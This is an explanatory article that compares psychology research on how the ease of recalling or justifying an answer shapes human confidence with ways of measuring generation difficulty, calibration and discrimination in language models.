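# Does difficulty in generating an answer signal uncertainty in language models as it does in people?

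## What difficulty and confidence mean for people and for language models

Fluency is the ease with which a person perceives, recalls or produces something, and also the feeling of that ease. People use it to judge their own knowledge, so they tend to trust an answer that comes to mind at once and doubt one they had to search for. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also produce some answers more readily than others, and researchers can measure the difference in several ways. This difference could warn users who have no other way to check an answer if a model produces false answers less readily than true ones, but it would mislead them if the model produces a popular error as readily as a fact.

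### One trivia question, two ways of answering

When a person answers a general-information question, "hard to produce" means that the search for an answer takes a long time. In *Norms of 300 General-Information Questions*, Nelson and Narens (1980) put 300 questions to 270 American undergraduates. They timed 43 of the students at a computer, from the appearance of the question to the first letter typed. When asked "What is the capital of France?", 91.5% of the 270 answered "Paris". The median correct answer began after 3.55 seconds, while students who got it wrong or gave up took a median of 14.38 seconds.

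The times are rough, though. The 43 came from a group of 144 students, and only about 15 of them missed the question, so the slow median is based on very few people. The times also include reading the question. A wordier question about a horse-like animal with black and white stripes took a median of 5.51 seconds to answer correctly, although even more students knew the answer. The very few who missed the zebra question answered faster, after 3.08 seconds.

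A language model's basic task, by contrast, is to predict which token, a word or piece of a word, is most likely to follow a given sequence (*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, 2024). The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program picks one token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. After the question about France, nearly all the probability should fall on "Paris". Asked for the capital of Australia, an example from Gabriel and Wang's *The First Token Knows* (2026), a weak model might give "Canberra" 0.6 and "Sydney" 0.35 (invented figures). "Hard to produce" would then mean that no single continuation is much more probable than the rest.

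The program can pick the token in two ways. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, so the weak model would answer "Canberra" every time. Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so ten runs would yield about six Canberras and three or four Sydneys. The probability of a whole text is the product of its token probabilities, each computed given the tokens before it, as *On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation* (2021) sets out:

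p(text | question) = p(token 1 | question) × p(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

If a model gives each token a probability of 0.9, a three-token answer has a probability of 0.73 and a ten-token answer has a probability of 0.35. Length alone lowers the score, so researchers often average the logarithms of the token probabilities (log-probabilities) instead.

### Why time per token says little

The time a language model takes to generate a token is a nearly useless sign of difficulty. An ordinary transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, passes every token through the same stack of layers. Raposo, Ritter and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mixture-of-Depths* that it spends the same computation on each token, although some tokens are harder to predict than others. Moosa, Lohit and colleagues (2026) still describe most large models that way in *Understanding Dynamic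 Compute Allocation in Recurrent Transformers*.

The computation per token grows with the length of the text, because the network relates each token to all the earlier ones. According to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), this part of the computation remains a relatively small share of the total while the text is shorter than about twelve times the model's width, the number of values that represent each token inside the network. For a width of 4,096, that is about 49,000 tokens. Even in longer texts, the extra computation depends on the length of the text and not on the difficulty of the next word.

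Some designs let the computation vary from token to token. In "early exit" models, a token can skip the remaining layers. Raposo and colleagues trained a router that scores tokens and sends only the highest-scoring ones through a given layer, but they fixed in advance how many it sends, so a hard passage gets no more total computation than an easy one of the same length. Moosa and colleagues built a model that can repeat a block of layers a different number of times for each token. On artificial tasks with controlled difficulty, it learned to use more repetitions for more complex tasks without any difficulty labels. On inputs larger than those in its training, it used more computation but still failed, so even when computation per token can be observed, more of it does not imply a right answer.

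An ordinary model can use more computation on a question only by writing more tokens. *CODA* (2026), a method for training models to adjust the length of their reasoning, uses output length as a practical proxy for computation. It also defines difficulty relative to the model, so the same question becomes easier as training improves the model. Difficulty is similarly relative for people, since naming the capital of Finland can be hard for one student and trivial for another.

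### Five signs of generation difficulty

Generation difficulty can mean any measurable sign that a model did not produce a text readily. The five main measures can give different results for the same text.

**Low token probability.** Gabriel and Wang look only at the first token that carries content, skipping openers such as "Answer:". They take the 100 most probable tokens at that position, rescale their probabilities to sum to 1, and compute the entropy H, a standard measure of how spread out a distribution is. Their score is 1 − H / log 100. It equals 1 when a single token holds all the probability, 0.85 when two tokens share it equally, and 0.5 when ten do. A model split evenly between Canberra and Sydney would score 0.85, which could be mistaken for an 85% chance of being right. The method needs access to the probabilities, and Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond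 Confidence*, note that closed models such as Anthropic's Claude series do not provide it. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) adds that token probabilities may be less reliable for recent reasoning models.

**Disagreement between samples.** A researcher asks the same question several times with sampling switched on and computes the sampling agreement, the share of answers that match. Matching exact strings would count "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" as different, so Gabriel and Wang also use a second model to test whether each answer implies the other. This method needs no access to probabilities, but with ten samples it takes eleven generations instead of one. Since sampling draws from the token probabilities, the two signs are closely related, and their scores correlated at 0.67 on average in Gabriel and Wang's tests. Neither sign exposes a falsehood to which the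 model gives high probability, because the samples will agree on it.

**A long reasoning trace.** Many recent models write intermediate text, the reasoning trace, before the final answer. *Exploring the System 1 Thinking Capability of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) includes a trace from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model of early 2025, on the question of which city the Sydney Opera House stands in. The trace opens with doubt that the answer is Sydney ("Wait, isn't it in a different place?"), moves on to Melbourne and Brisbane, and ends with Petersham. A reader would take that much text on such a simple question as a bad sign, and in this case would be right. But length also depends on training. According to *CODA*, training penalizes tokens, and a higher penalty makes the model stop earlier, so the same number of tokens can mean different things in two models.

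The reasons, evidence or explanations a model produces in favour of an answer can be **unlikely or incoherent**. In the Petersham trace, the model offers a shopping centre and a vague report that the Opera House is nearby. It also calls Sydney "the capital" while looking for the building elsewhere. A researcher could score such reasons by their token probability, or check whether they contradict one another, and test whether false answers come with worse reasons. This is separate from measuring the trace's length, since a justification of any length can be sound or absurd.

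Verbalized confidence is the degree of certainty a model states when asked, such as a whole number from 0 to 100. Bhattacharyya and colleagues also had their twelve models rate six other qualities after each answer, including effort and ability, on a scale from 1 to 10. They always asked for confidence last so that it could not influence the other ratings. They did not define effort or take a position on whether the ratings reflect real self-monitoring. That caution seems right, because a one-word answer to a hard question takes an ordinary model no more computation than a one-word answer to an easy one, so a rating of 8 for effort need not correspond to any extra work.

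One common method, called p(true), combines self-report with token probability. After the model answers, the researcher asks it in a second prompt whether the answer is true, then records the probability of the token "true" instead of the model's stated word (Steyvers and Peters, 2025, *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*).

### Speed, feeling and judgment

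For people, "ease" covers three things. Objective ease is measured by how long a person takes to answer. Felt ease is the experience of an answer coming smoothly or with effort. The judgment is what the person concludes from that experience, such as being 90% sure.

Response times and people's judgments of what they know are simpler to record than how easy recall feels. Nelson and Narens timed students' answers, then asked the same students to rate how sure they were that they would recognise the answer to each question they had missed. In *General knowledge norms*, Wertgen and Richter (2023) tested a German version with 356 questions on 512 participants, recording response times and asking for confidence from 0 to 100% after each answer. Neither study asked how easy recall had felt. Wertgen and Richter found that average confidence in a question rose closely with the share of people who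 answered it correctly (r = .93). Because this correlation is between averages for whole questions, it does not show how well one person can tell her own right answers from her wrong ones. Participants were fairly confident in some of their errors.

In a model, token probability, sampling agreement and trace length can take the place of human response time as measures of difficulty, and verbalized confidence can take the place of a person's confidence judgment. Felt ease has no agreed counterpart. Steyvers and Peters write that human confidence is typically thought to need a second-order representation, a separate evaluation of the mental states that led to the answer, and that models may not form one unless prompted to. A model's counterpart to felt ease would have to be an internal signal that varies with difficulty and influences the confidence the model states.

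### Three questions that often run together

Anyone with an answer key and either the model's probabilities or enough sampled answers can test whether difficulty correlates with error. The test does not rely on the model's statements about itself.

A system uses difficulty to judge its own answers if its stated confidence falls because an answer was hard to produce. A language model could report "95% sure" every time even though its token probabilities separate its right answers from its wrong ones quite well. Or its stated confidence could drop whenever a question contains a rare name, whether or not the answer was hard to produce. A correlation between difficulty and stated confidence is not enough to show that the model uses difficulty, because the topic of the question could affect both. To show that, a researcher has to change the difficulty, or the model's internal signal of it, and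 measure whether stated confidence changes.

Whether a language model should treat difficulty as a sign of uncertainty depends on the task and on what other evidence is available. Benjamin, Bjork and Schwartz (1998) recognized that when people recall something easily now, they very often recall it easily later, but worried about tasks where relying on ease of retrieval could mislead them. A model that had learned to lower its confidence when an answer was difficult to generate could likewise do well on trivia and badly on questions where the popular answer is false.

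Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition in LLMs*, also distinguish stated confidence that matches a model's internal uncertainty from stated confidence that matches its accuracy. They call the first kind faithful. Suppose a model's samples agree 60% of the time on a set of questions, it reports 60% confidence, and it gets 30% of them right. The reported confidence is faithful, but a user who relies on it will expect twice as many correct answers as the model gives.

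### Ranking answers and matching the odds

Separating right answers from wrong ones and being calibrated are different properties of a confidence measure, so two findings about models that look contradictory can both hold. Steyvers and Peters report that measures from token probabilities consistently separate right from wrong answers better than verbalized confidence does. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* cites a finding that verbalized confidence can be better calibrated than raw token probabilities in models fine-tuned on human feedback.

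Discrimination is the extent to which a model's correct answers get higher confidence scores than its wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose a model's two correct answers get scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and its two wrong answers get 0.7 and 0.3. Of the four possible pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, the correct answer scores higher in every pair except 0.6 and 0.7. AUROC is therefore three out of four, or 0.75, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

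Calibration is how closely the scores match the actual rate of success. Mean confidence here is 0.625 and accuracy is 0.5, so the model is overconfident by 0.125. Subtracting 0.125 from every score makes the averages match but leaves AUROC at 0.75, because the order of the scores has not changed. If the model reported 0.5 for all four answers, its mean confidence would equal its accuracy, but a user could not tell from the scores which two answers to believe. Discrimination is therefore the more basic property for a warning sign. A researcher with an answer key can rescale badly calibrated scores, but rescaling that preserves their order cannot improve the ranking.

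Averages can also hide errors that cancel out. The common remedy is expected calibration error. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) defines it by grouping answers into bins of similar confidence and averaging the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across bins, weighted by the number of answers in each. With two bins split at 0.5, the four answers above give an error of 0.125. With ten bins, each answer has its own bin and the error is 0.375. Four answers are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the choice of bins affects larger samples too, so published figures are comparable only when they use similar bins.

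Real systems can be tolerable at ranking their answers by likelihood of being correct and still be badly calibrated. In an example from Steyvers and Peters, GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, reached an AUROC of 0.778 on multiple-choice questions but was overconfident throughout. Some signs of difficulty, such as the length of a reasoning trace, can be tested only for ranking. An answer with a 4,000-token trace can be ranked below one with a 300-token trace, but length is not a probability, so its calibration can't be tested until someone converts lengths into success rates.

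AUROC can rise simply because the answerer is better at the task, so comparisons between people and models should also account for task performance. Liu and colleagues describe a correction from psychology, the M-ratio, which divides how well confidence separates right from wrong answers by how well the answerer performs the task. A value of 1 means that confidence captures all the information that went into the answers. The correction works most directly on multiple-choice tasks and is harder to extend to free-form answers, which are most of what people ask language models for.

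## Experiments on how easily answers come to mind in people

People are usually more confident in answers that come to mind quickly, but knowing a fact well could produce both the speed and the confidence. To find out whether ease itself raises confidence, a researcher has to make an answer come more easily without giving the person a better reason to believe it.

### Planting an answer

In *Remembering Mistaken for Knowing* (Kelley and Lindsay, 1993), participants read a list of answers before taking a general-knowledge test with questions such as "What was Buffalo Bill's last name?" The list could include the correct answer, Cody, or a related wrong one, Hickok, the surname of another Wild West figure. According to the National Research Council's *Illusions of Comprehension, Competence, and Remembering* (1994), people who had read "Cody" gave that answer faster, more often and with more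 confidence. People who had read "Hickok" became more likely to give that wrong answer, and to give it confidently.

The wrong names are stronger evidence than the correct ones because reading "Hickok" could not have taught anyone Buffalo Bill's name, while reading "Cody" might have reminded some participants of a fact they had half forgotten and so justified their extra confidence. Participants might still have assumed that the listed names were correct answers, which would have made remembering "Hickok" from the list a fair reason for confidence. But Kelley and Lindsay found similar effects even when they warned people about the list, and argued that the effects could occur without any conscious memory of having read the name.

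Reading a name makes it both more familiar and quicker to retrieve, and the design does not separate these effects. But both are forms of fluency, and neither depended on whether the name was correct.

A warning also failed in an earlier experiment by Jacoby and Kelley (1987), which the National Research Council describes. Participants solved anagrams such as "fscar" and rated how difficult each would be for other people. They had already read a list of the solutions to half of the anagrams, and they solved those faster and rated them easier for others than the other half, which were equally difficult. Telling participants about this effect did not remove it unless they also had to check whether they recognised each solution from the list. Participants who had just read "scarf" could not tell how hard "fscar" would otherwise have seemed, so they could not correct the feeling of ease and had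 to judge by something else.

### Partial information and the feeling of knowing

Ease can influence people even when no answer comes to mind. A person may be sure she knows an actor's name even though she can't recall it, which psychologists call the feeling of knowing. In a typical experiment, people who fail to answer a question estimate their chance of picking the answer out of a list, and then try to do so. Their estimates usually predict their success better than chance, but far from perfectly.

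Hart, who began this research in the 1960s, proposed that an internal monitor detects whether an answer is in memory even when the person cannot retrieve it. Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know?*, compares such a monitor to a computer's directory, which shows that a file exists without opening it. If people had such a monitor, the feeling of knowing should be accurate, and psychologists would need a special explanation for the cases where it is wrong.

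According to Koriat's accessibility model, people judge whether they know an answer by starting to search for it, not by checking a directory of what is in memory. They base the judgment on the fragments of the word, associations and related facts that come to mind, and on how easily these come. They cannot directly tell correct fragments from incorrect ones, so both strengthen the feeling of knowing.

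Earlier experiments had not properly tested the accessibility model's prediction that recalling wrong letters also strengthens people's feeling that they would recognise the right answer. Blake (1973) had people memorise strings of three letters. The share who felt they would recognise the string rose from 32% when they recalled none of its letters to 73% when they recalled two. But Blake made everyone write down three letters and counted only the correct ones, so the result could not show whether wrong letters had any effect. Koriat let people report only the letters they remembered, so that he could count right and wrong letters separately.

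Koriat argued that a feeling of knowing can be accurate even though it doesn't depend on whether the answer that comes to mind is correct. In a simplified version of his argument, a student feels that she knows the answer whenever any answer comes to mind, and only then. Suppose that on a test of 100 questions, something comes to mind for 60, and 50 of those answers are correct. Her feeling of knowing is then right five times out of six. On another test, with questions that invite popular misconceptions, she would feel the same about her 60 answers, but perhaps only 12 would be correct (these figures are invented).

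The accuracy of the feeling of knowing therefore depends on the share of correct answers among those that come to mind, not on how hard the test is. A student who can't think of an answer to most questions on a very hard test can still have an accurate feeling of knowing. Koriat thinks that in ordinary remembering, the answers that come to mind are usually correct, because something a person has stored is more likely to produce a correct report than a wrong one. When people recall a list of words, for example, they leave many out but add few that were not on it.

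### Questions that attract wrong answers

Koriat (1995), in *Dissociating Knowing and the Feeling of Knowing*, tested the argument with 95 general-knowledge questions and 36 psychology students. He scored each question on accessibility, the share of students who wrote any answer (right or wrong), and output-bound accuracy, the share of those answers that were right. Only six students answered a question about Bob Dylan's original surname, but all six wrote Zimmerman, so the question had low accessibility and perfect accuracy. Fourteen answered a question about the first Roman emperor, but none wrote the correct answer, Augustus.

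For every question, the students also rated their chance of picking the right answer from four options, and they later took that test. To see whether accessibility mattered apart from accuracy, Koriat compared two sets of 37 questions. About 54% of the answers to each set were correct, but on average 25% of students had answered each question in one set and 65% in the other. Students gave higher ratings to the set that more of them had answered, although they did not do reliably better on it in the four-option test.

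Across all 95 questions, the ratings distinguished quite well between questions that students got right and wrong, with a mean gamma correlation of 0.49. Gamma uses pairs of questions that a student rated differently and of which she got only one right. It is the share of pairs in which the question she got right had the higher rating, minus the share in which it had the lower one. A gamma of 0.49 means that the question she got right had the higher rating in about 75% of these pairs. If there were no tied ratings, that percentage would be the AUROC.

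Gamma depended heavily on the type of question. It was 0.69 on the 52 questions that drew mostly correct answers and −0.05 on the 37 deceptive questions, which drew mostly wrong ones. When students were most confident about deceptive questions, they put their chances of choosing correctly at 94% on average but did so 31% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Koriat found a similar contrast (0.50 and −0.05) when he looked only at questions that a student had left blank, so the failure was not only due to students defending wrong answers they had already written down.

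In a second experiment, 30 students had five seconds to rate each question, too little time for a proper search. They later chose between two options, one of which was a common error. Koriat matched the ordinary and deceptive questions on accessibility and added a set that rarely brought any answer to mind. The results below exclude the few questions that students answered within the five seconds.

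| Questions | Mean rating | Correct choices | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 73.3% | 0.31 |
| Deceptive | 76.4% | 43.9% | −0.18 |
| Few answers come to mind | 58.7% | 45.1% | 0.02 |

Students felt equally sure about ordinary and deceptive questions but did far better on the ordinary ones. On deceptive questions, 24 of the 30 students did worse when their feeling of knowing was stronger. The test contributed to this reversal, because the wrong one of its two options was an error that had already tempted other students. The students tested would probably have done better with an unrelated wrong option.

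Students' ratings were also no lower for deceptive questions that had drawn a wider range of wrong answers. Students rated their chances at 77.5% on questions that had produced no more than three different wrong answers in the first experiment, and at 78.4% on those that had produced four or more, such as which state Yale University is in. If a question that divides students also brings conflicting ideas to mind in each of them, the conflict did not make them less confident, at least within five seconds. A researcher measuring how often a language model's sampled answers agree would treat the same spread of answers as a sign of uncertainty.

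Koriat chose questions that already differed in accessibility, so they may have differed in other ways too. Questions that draw many answers may be about more familiar topics, and familiarity can create a feeling of knowing on its own. Reder and Ritter (1992), whose work the National Research Council also reviews, showed people parts of arithmetic problems beforehand. Repeated exposure to the parts raised the feeling of knowing more than exposure to the solutions did. In *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics*, Koriat and Levy-Sadot (2001) propose that familiarity with the question acts first, and that accessibility matters later and only if the question is familiar enough.

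### Answers that come easily and do not last

Ease can also mislead people about a correct answer if they use it to predict something it doesn't indicate. Benjamin and colleagues gave 80 students 20 easy-to-moderate trivia questions. Students pressed a key when they thought of an answer, then typed it. They also estimated the chance that they could write the answer again about 20 minutes later, on a blank sheet and without seeing the questions. The researchers divided each student's answers into four groups by speed, with average times of 2.8, 3.9, 5.5 and 10.0 seconds.

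The faster an answer came to mind, the more likely students thought they were to recall it later, but they recalled slower answers more often. Response time had a gamma correlation of −0.35 with predicted recall and 0.13 with actual recall. Students' predictions did not help identify which answers they would recall (gamma = −0.04).

According to Benjamin and colleagues, the two tasks draw on different kinds of memory. Answering a trivia question requires searching general knowledge, while writing the same answer later on a blank sheet requires remembering the event of giving it. A ten-second search leaves a stronger memory of that event than an instant answer does. How quickly an answer comes to mind can be a useful cue, but the students used it to predict their performance on a task where quicker answers were harder to recall.

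The researchers did not control how easily each answer came, so students may have predicted good recall for "Paris" because they knew the fact well rather than because it came quickly. Benjamin and colleagues reply that whatever made an answer well known should also have improved later recall. This reply isn't decisive, because under their own explanation a well-known answer can leave a weak memory of the event. They have a better reply, based on an experiment by Lee, Narens and Nelson (1993) in which words shown too briefly for people to notice raised their predictions of recall but left actual recall unchanged.

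Their next experiment used word lists. 103 students saw six lists of 13 unrelated words and wrote down what they remembered immediately after each list. People tend to begin with the last few words, which are still in short-term memory. At the end of the session, the students recalled 49% of the words they had written in the first quarter of each attempt, compared with 60% to 62% of the words from the other quarters. But they had predicted the lowest recall, 42%, for words from the last quarter, which had taken the most effort to remember, and about the same recall (51% to 53%) for words from each of the first three quarters.

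In a third experiment, Benjamin and colleagues themselves chose which word pair to test from each list of five, and people's predictions again followed how easily the pair first came to mind. They took this procedure from Madigan and McCabe (1971), who found that recall of the last pair in a list fell from nearly 100% on an immediate test to about 0% on a later one, while recall of the first pair fell only from about 40% to 28%.

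### Large print

How a word looks can also influence how likely people think they are to remember it. In *Memory Predictions Are Influenced by Perceptual Information*, Rhodes and Castel (2008) had 20 students study words in 18-point or 48-point type and rate from 0 to 100 how confident they were of recalling each one. The ratings averaged 60.8 for words in large type and 48.6 for words in small type, but the students recalled both about equally well.

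In a second experiment, 28 students studied and recalled one list, then did the same with another. Their average rating fell from 47 to 32, so they had apparently learned from the first test that they were too optimistic. But they gave higher ratings to large words on both lists, although they recalled 21.2% of the large words and 21.1% of the small ones over the whole experiment. The effect also persisted after a warning that size has little effect on memory.

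Rhodes and Castel attribute the effect to ease of reading, and it disappeared when they made the large words harder to read. But people may also believe that large print marks important words, and hard-to-read print may not look important. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people use irrelevant cues than that they always rely on ease.

### How much answer speed is worth

On ordinary questions, right answers tend to come faster than wrong ones. Nelson and Narens recorded this pattern when they asked people for the capital of France. In Koriat's experiments with letter strings, people also retrieved correct information faster than incorrect information.

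Speed may also explain a result that seems to count against the accessibility model. In Koriat's first experiment with general-knowledge questions, students gave an average rating of 94.8% after correct answers, 84.2% after wrong answers and 59.1% after blanks. If people could not tell right answers from wrong ones at all, the first two figures should be about equal. Hart's internal monitor would explain the ten-point gap, but so would speed, if the correct answers came more easily. In the second experiment, students could give an answer only if it came within five seconds, and the average ratings were 99.1% after correct answers and 98.0% after wrong ones. If speed had produced the gap, the time limit should shrink it, as happened here, although ratings so close to 100% left little room for a difference.

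Those quick answers also give a rough idea of how well speed indicates accuracy. Of the 136 quick answers to ordinary questions, 89.7% were correct, about 12 points more than the 78.1% when students in the first experiment answered at their own pace. Of the 80 quick answers to deceptive questions, 25% were correct, 6.5 points more than the 18.5% at the students' own pace. Among quick answers alone, accuracy differed by 65 points between the two kinds of question. The comparison between quick and self-paced answers is crude, because they came from different groups of students and the second group was told not to search deliberately. Still, an answer's accuracy would be much easier to predict from whether the question was deceptive than from the fact that the answer came within five seconds.

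Pansky and Goldsmith gave participants 30 multiple-choice questions and asked how likely each chosen answer was to be correct. According to the Psychonomic Society's *I know this guy. But wait, what was his name?*, confidence seemed to depend on how easily an answer came relative to earlier answers in the test. So people could be more confident in an answer that took four seconds if it followed hard questions than if it followed easy ones, even if it was equally likely to be right in both cases.

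### When ease depends on knowledge

Kelley and Lindsay's experiment is the best evidence that ease causes confidence, because the researchers controlled which answers would come easily. Ease can still be a useful cue. Koriat (2008) describes the common view among psychologists that judgments of one's own knowledge are inferences, which are not guaranteed to be accurate. An inference from ease works if the answer came easily because the person knew it, but fails if it came easily because she had just read it or because it is a common mistake.

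Dunlosky and Nelson (1992) showed that the timing of people's judgments can greatly affect their accuracy. Participants studied pairs of words such as "ocean–tree" and predicted whether they would later recall "tree" on seeing "ocean". Immediately after studying the pair, anyone can produce "tree" from short-term memory, and predictions made then had little value. According to the National Research Council, predictions became almost perfect when participants waited several minutes and saw only "ocean". By then, "tree" came to mind easily only if they had learned the pair. Spellman and Bjork (1992) pointed out that trying to recall the word is also practice for the later test, which may explain some of the improvement.

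Even when a feeling of ease is distorted, it can predict difficulty better than a poor rule does. In the anagram experiments, some participants saw each solution immediately before its anagram, so they had no experience of solving it and had to rely on rules, such as that rare words are harder to find. Their difficulty ratings predicted other people's solving times less well than the ratings of participants who had read half the solutions in advance. The earlier reading had made some anagrams seem too easy to the second group, but their own solving times still depended partly on how hard each anagram was.

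## Experiments on how hard people find it to list reasons

People who have settled on an answer can still struggle to produce supporting content, meaning reasons or evidence for it. If the struggle makes them less sure of the answer, they are treating difficulty as a sign of uncertainty. Psychologists have mostly tested this by asking some people for a few reasons or examples and others for many. The expected result, called the ease-of-retrieval effect, is that people asked for many end up less convinced because producing them felt hard.

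### Six examples or twelve

In 1973 Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In one of their studies, people overestimated how many words begin with the letter r and underestimated how many have r as their third letter. But people can also think of more words that begin with r, so they may have judged by the number of words they thought of rather than by how easily the words came to mind. Schwarz, Bless and colleagues (1991), in *Ease of retrieval as information*, therefore designed a task in which the easier search produces fewer examples.

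In one experiment, 40 female students at a German university were asked to describe either 6 or 12 situations in which they had behaved assertively, or 6 or 12 in which they had behaved unassertively. They then rated their own assertiveness on 10-point scales. In pretests, most students had easily come up with eight or nine examples but found it very hard to get past ten. A student who judges by content should rate herself higher after 12 assertive examples than after 6, because she has twice as much evidence. If she judges by how the task felt, she may conclude that a truly assertive person would not have to search so hard, and rate herself lower.

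Students who described 6 assertive episodes rated their assertiveness at 6.3 on average, and those who described 12 rated it at 5.2. Among students who described unassertive episodes, the average was 5.2 after 6 episodes and 6.2 after 12. So students who described 12 unassertive episodes considered themselves more assertive than students who described 12 assertive ones. But each group had only 9 or 10 students. If the number of episodes made no difference, chance would produce a pattern this strong about 7% of the time, and psychologists usually require less than 5%. A second experiment, with 158 students, met that standard, although the differences were only about half a point on a 9-point scale.

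The content of the lists could still explain the result if students ran out of good examples and filled the longer lists with weak ones. To check this, two judges rated the last two examples in the lists of five students per condition from the second experiment. The final examples in lists of 12 were at least as clear as those in lists of 6, and the examples of unassertive behavior were more extreme. With so few lists, the judges could have missed a slight decline in quality, but not a severe one.

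### Blaming the music

If students treat difficulty as evidence about themselves, they should stop doing so when something else could have caused the difficulty. In a third experiment, 78 women listed their examples while listening to meditation music. Schwarz and colleagues told some that the music helped people remember assertive behaviour, and others that it helped people remember feeling insecure. A woman struggling to find 12 assertive examples could blame the music if she thought it brought back insecure memories, but not if she thought it was helping her. A woman who easily found 6 could credit the music if she thought it helped her remember assertive behaviour.

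| Examples recalled | Could the music explain how the task felt? | Self-rating after 6 | Self-rating after 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assertive | No | 5.6 | 4.5 |
| Assertive | Yes | 3.9 | 4.8 |
| Unassertive | No | 3.1 | 4.4 |
| Unassertive | Yes | 5.1 | 4.0 |

When the music could not explain how the task felt, the women again rated themselves less assertive after 12 assertive examples than after 6, but when it could, they rated themselves more assertive after 12. This reversal is the original paper's best evidence that people were interpreting a feeling, since the recall task was the same in both cases. The evidence is fragile because each average comes from 9 or 10 women, and the women did not find 12 examples reliably harder than 6 (6.7 against 5.9 on a 9-point difficulty scale). A similar manipulation in the second experiment, telling students that most other people found the task easy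 or hard, made no significant difference.

The same design produced a larger effect when people judged their own memory. Winkielman, Schwarz and Belli (1998), in *The Role of Ease of Retrieval and Attribution in Memory Judgments*, had students recall childhood events and asked whether there were large parts of their childhood they could not remember. Of those who recalled 4 events, 19% said yes, compared with 46% of those who recalled 12. Among students who were told beforehand that most people find recalling 12 difficult, 27% said yes. These groups were also small, at 21 to 28 students each.

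### The average of 263 studies

*Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?* (Weingarten and Hutchinson, 2018) combined 263 studies from 142 papers. When researchers expected the usual effect and asked for a judgment directly about what people had recalled, the average correlation between the number of examples requested and the judgment was 0.253. That is a gap of about half a standard deviation between people asked for few examples and people asked for many.

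That average is probably too high, because studies that find an effect are easier to publish than studies that find none. Weingarten and Hutchinson's three estimates of the average after correcting for this bias were 0.193, 0.159 and 0.104. All three were reliably above zero, and they preferred the first.

The feeling of difficulty seems to explain only part of the effect. In studies that asked people how hard the task had felt, their ratings accounted for between a third and a half of the effect. Another possible cause is that people who have to find many examples also think of more counterexamples, which would give them better reasons for doubt however hard the task felt.

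Weingarten and Hutchinson also had to rely on researchers' stated predictions to sort the studies. The average correlation was −0.178 in conditions where researchers predicted that the effect would weaken or reverse, and 0.121 when these were combined with conditions where they predicted the usual effect. If some researchers wrote their predictions after seeing their results, this sorting would make the usual effect look stronger than it is.

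The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack makes that accusation in *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?*, a 2021 post on his blog, Replication Index. He also argues that the preferred correction gave too much influence to seven results from samples of fewer than ten people. Six of the seven came from one dissertation on 198 children, whose data Weingarten and Hutchinson had entered as many small subgroups. When Schimmack gave larger samples more weight, the corrected effect fell to 0.006. He then analysed one main test from each of 128 published studies, and the corrected effect was again close to zero. Of these tests, 83% were statistically significant, but he estimated that only 8% would have been if researchers had published every test they ran.

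His correction treats the larger effects in small studies as a product of selective publication, but researchers may also choose small samples when they have good reason to expect a large effect. Weighting the studies by size also meant that a few very large ones strongly influenced the result.

### Two large replications

Yeager, Krosnick and colleagues (2019), in *Moderation of classic social psychological effects by demographics*, repeated tests of seven well-known effects on representative samples of American adults. They found six, though these were weaker on average than in earlier studies of college students. They did not find the seventh, the ease-of-retrieval effect on assertiveness, in a test of about 1,300 people. Weingarten and Hutchinson had already included very large unpublished studies by Yeager and Krosnick in their average, so this result is not entirely new evidence against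 the effect.

Groncki, Beaudry and Sauer (2021), in *Investigating the ease-of-retrieval effect in an eyewitness context*, came closer to testing whether people doubt an answer they find hard to justify. In their first study, 343 people made an eyewitness identification and then gave a smaller or larger number of reasons for it. In two more studies, 350 and 312 people listed instances of having a strong or a weak memory. The number of reasons or instances had no effect on how confident people were in their identifications, or on related judgments such as how good a view they had had. A fourth study repeated the original assertiveness experiment with 661 people and also found no effect. People found the longer task harder in three of the four studies, so a failure to notice the difficulty cannot explain most of these null results.

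The two large assertiveness studies had enough participants to rule out an effect of the usual size. Calculated from the test statistics on Replication Index, the correlation was about 0.03 in the national sample and 0.05 in the 2021 replication, compared with 0.29 and 0.21 in the first two German experiments. Allowing for sampling error, the true correlation could be as high as about 0.09 based on the national sample, or 0.12 based on the replication, both well below Weingarten and Hutchinson's preferred estimate of 0.193.

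Self-rated assertiveness may be a poor measure for detecting the effect, however, because people have had years to form an opinion of their own personality, and a few minutes of difficult recall may not change it. Weingarten and Hutchinson did find smaller effects when people recalled things about themselves, despite expecting larger ones.

### Reasons to believe a headline

People are less likely to have a settled opinion about a news story they have just seen. In *Limits of the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect in Real and Fake News Credibility Judgments* (2026), 128 people read six headlines, three real and three fake, which other students had rated as neither clearly credible nor clearly false. For each headline, participants wrote two or six reasons why it might be true, or two or six why it might be false, and then rated its credibility from 1 to 9.

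Writing six reasons instead of two made no reliable difference to how people rated the headlines, but ratings did depend on which side they argued. Ratings averaged 4.92 after people wrote reasons to believe a headline and 3.65 after they wrote reasons against. People also gave higher ratings to headlines that seemed familiar (r = 0.40). In a second experiment, 135 people wrote only supporting reasons, and some had just 20 seconds for each. The researchers thought time pressure would make people rely more on how the task felt, but the number of reasons still had no effect.

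Participants found even two reasons hard to list, which limits what the null result can show. In the first experiment, the median difficulty rating was 6.83 out of 9 for two reasons and 8.00 for six. Participants may also have rated headlines to match their reasons because they thought the researchers expected it. The paper presents its findings as a limit on the ease-of-retrieval effect, not a refutation of it.

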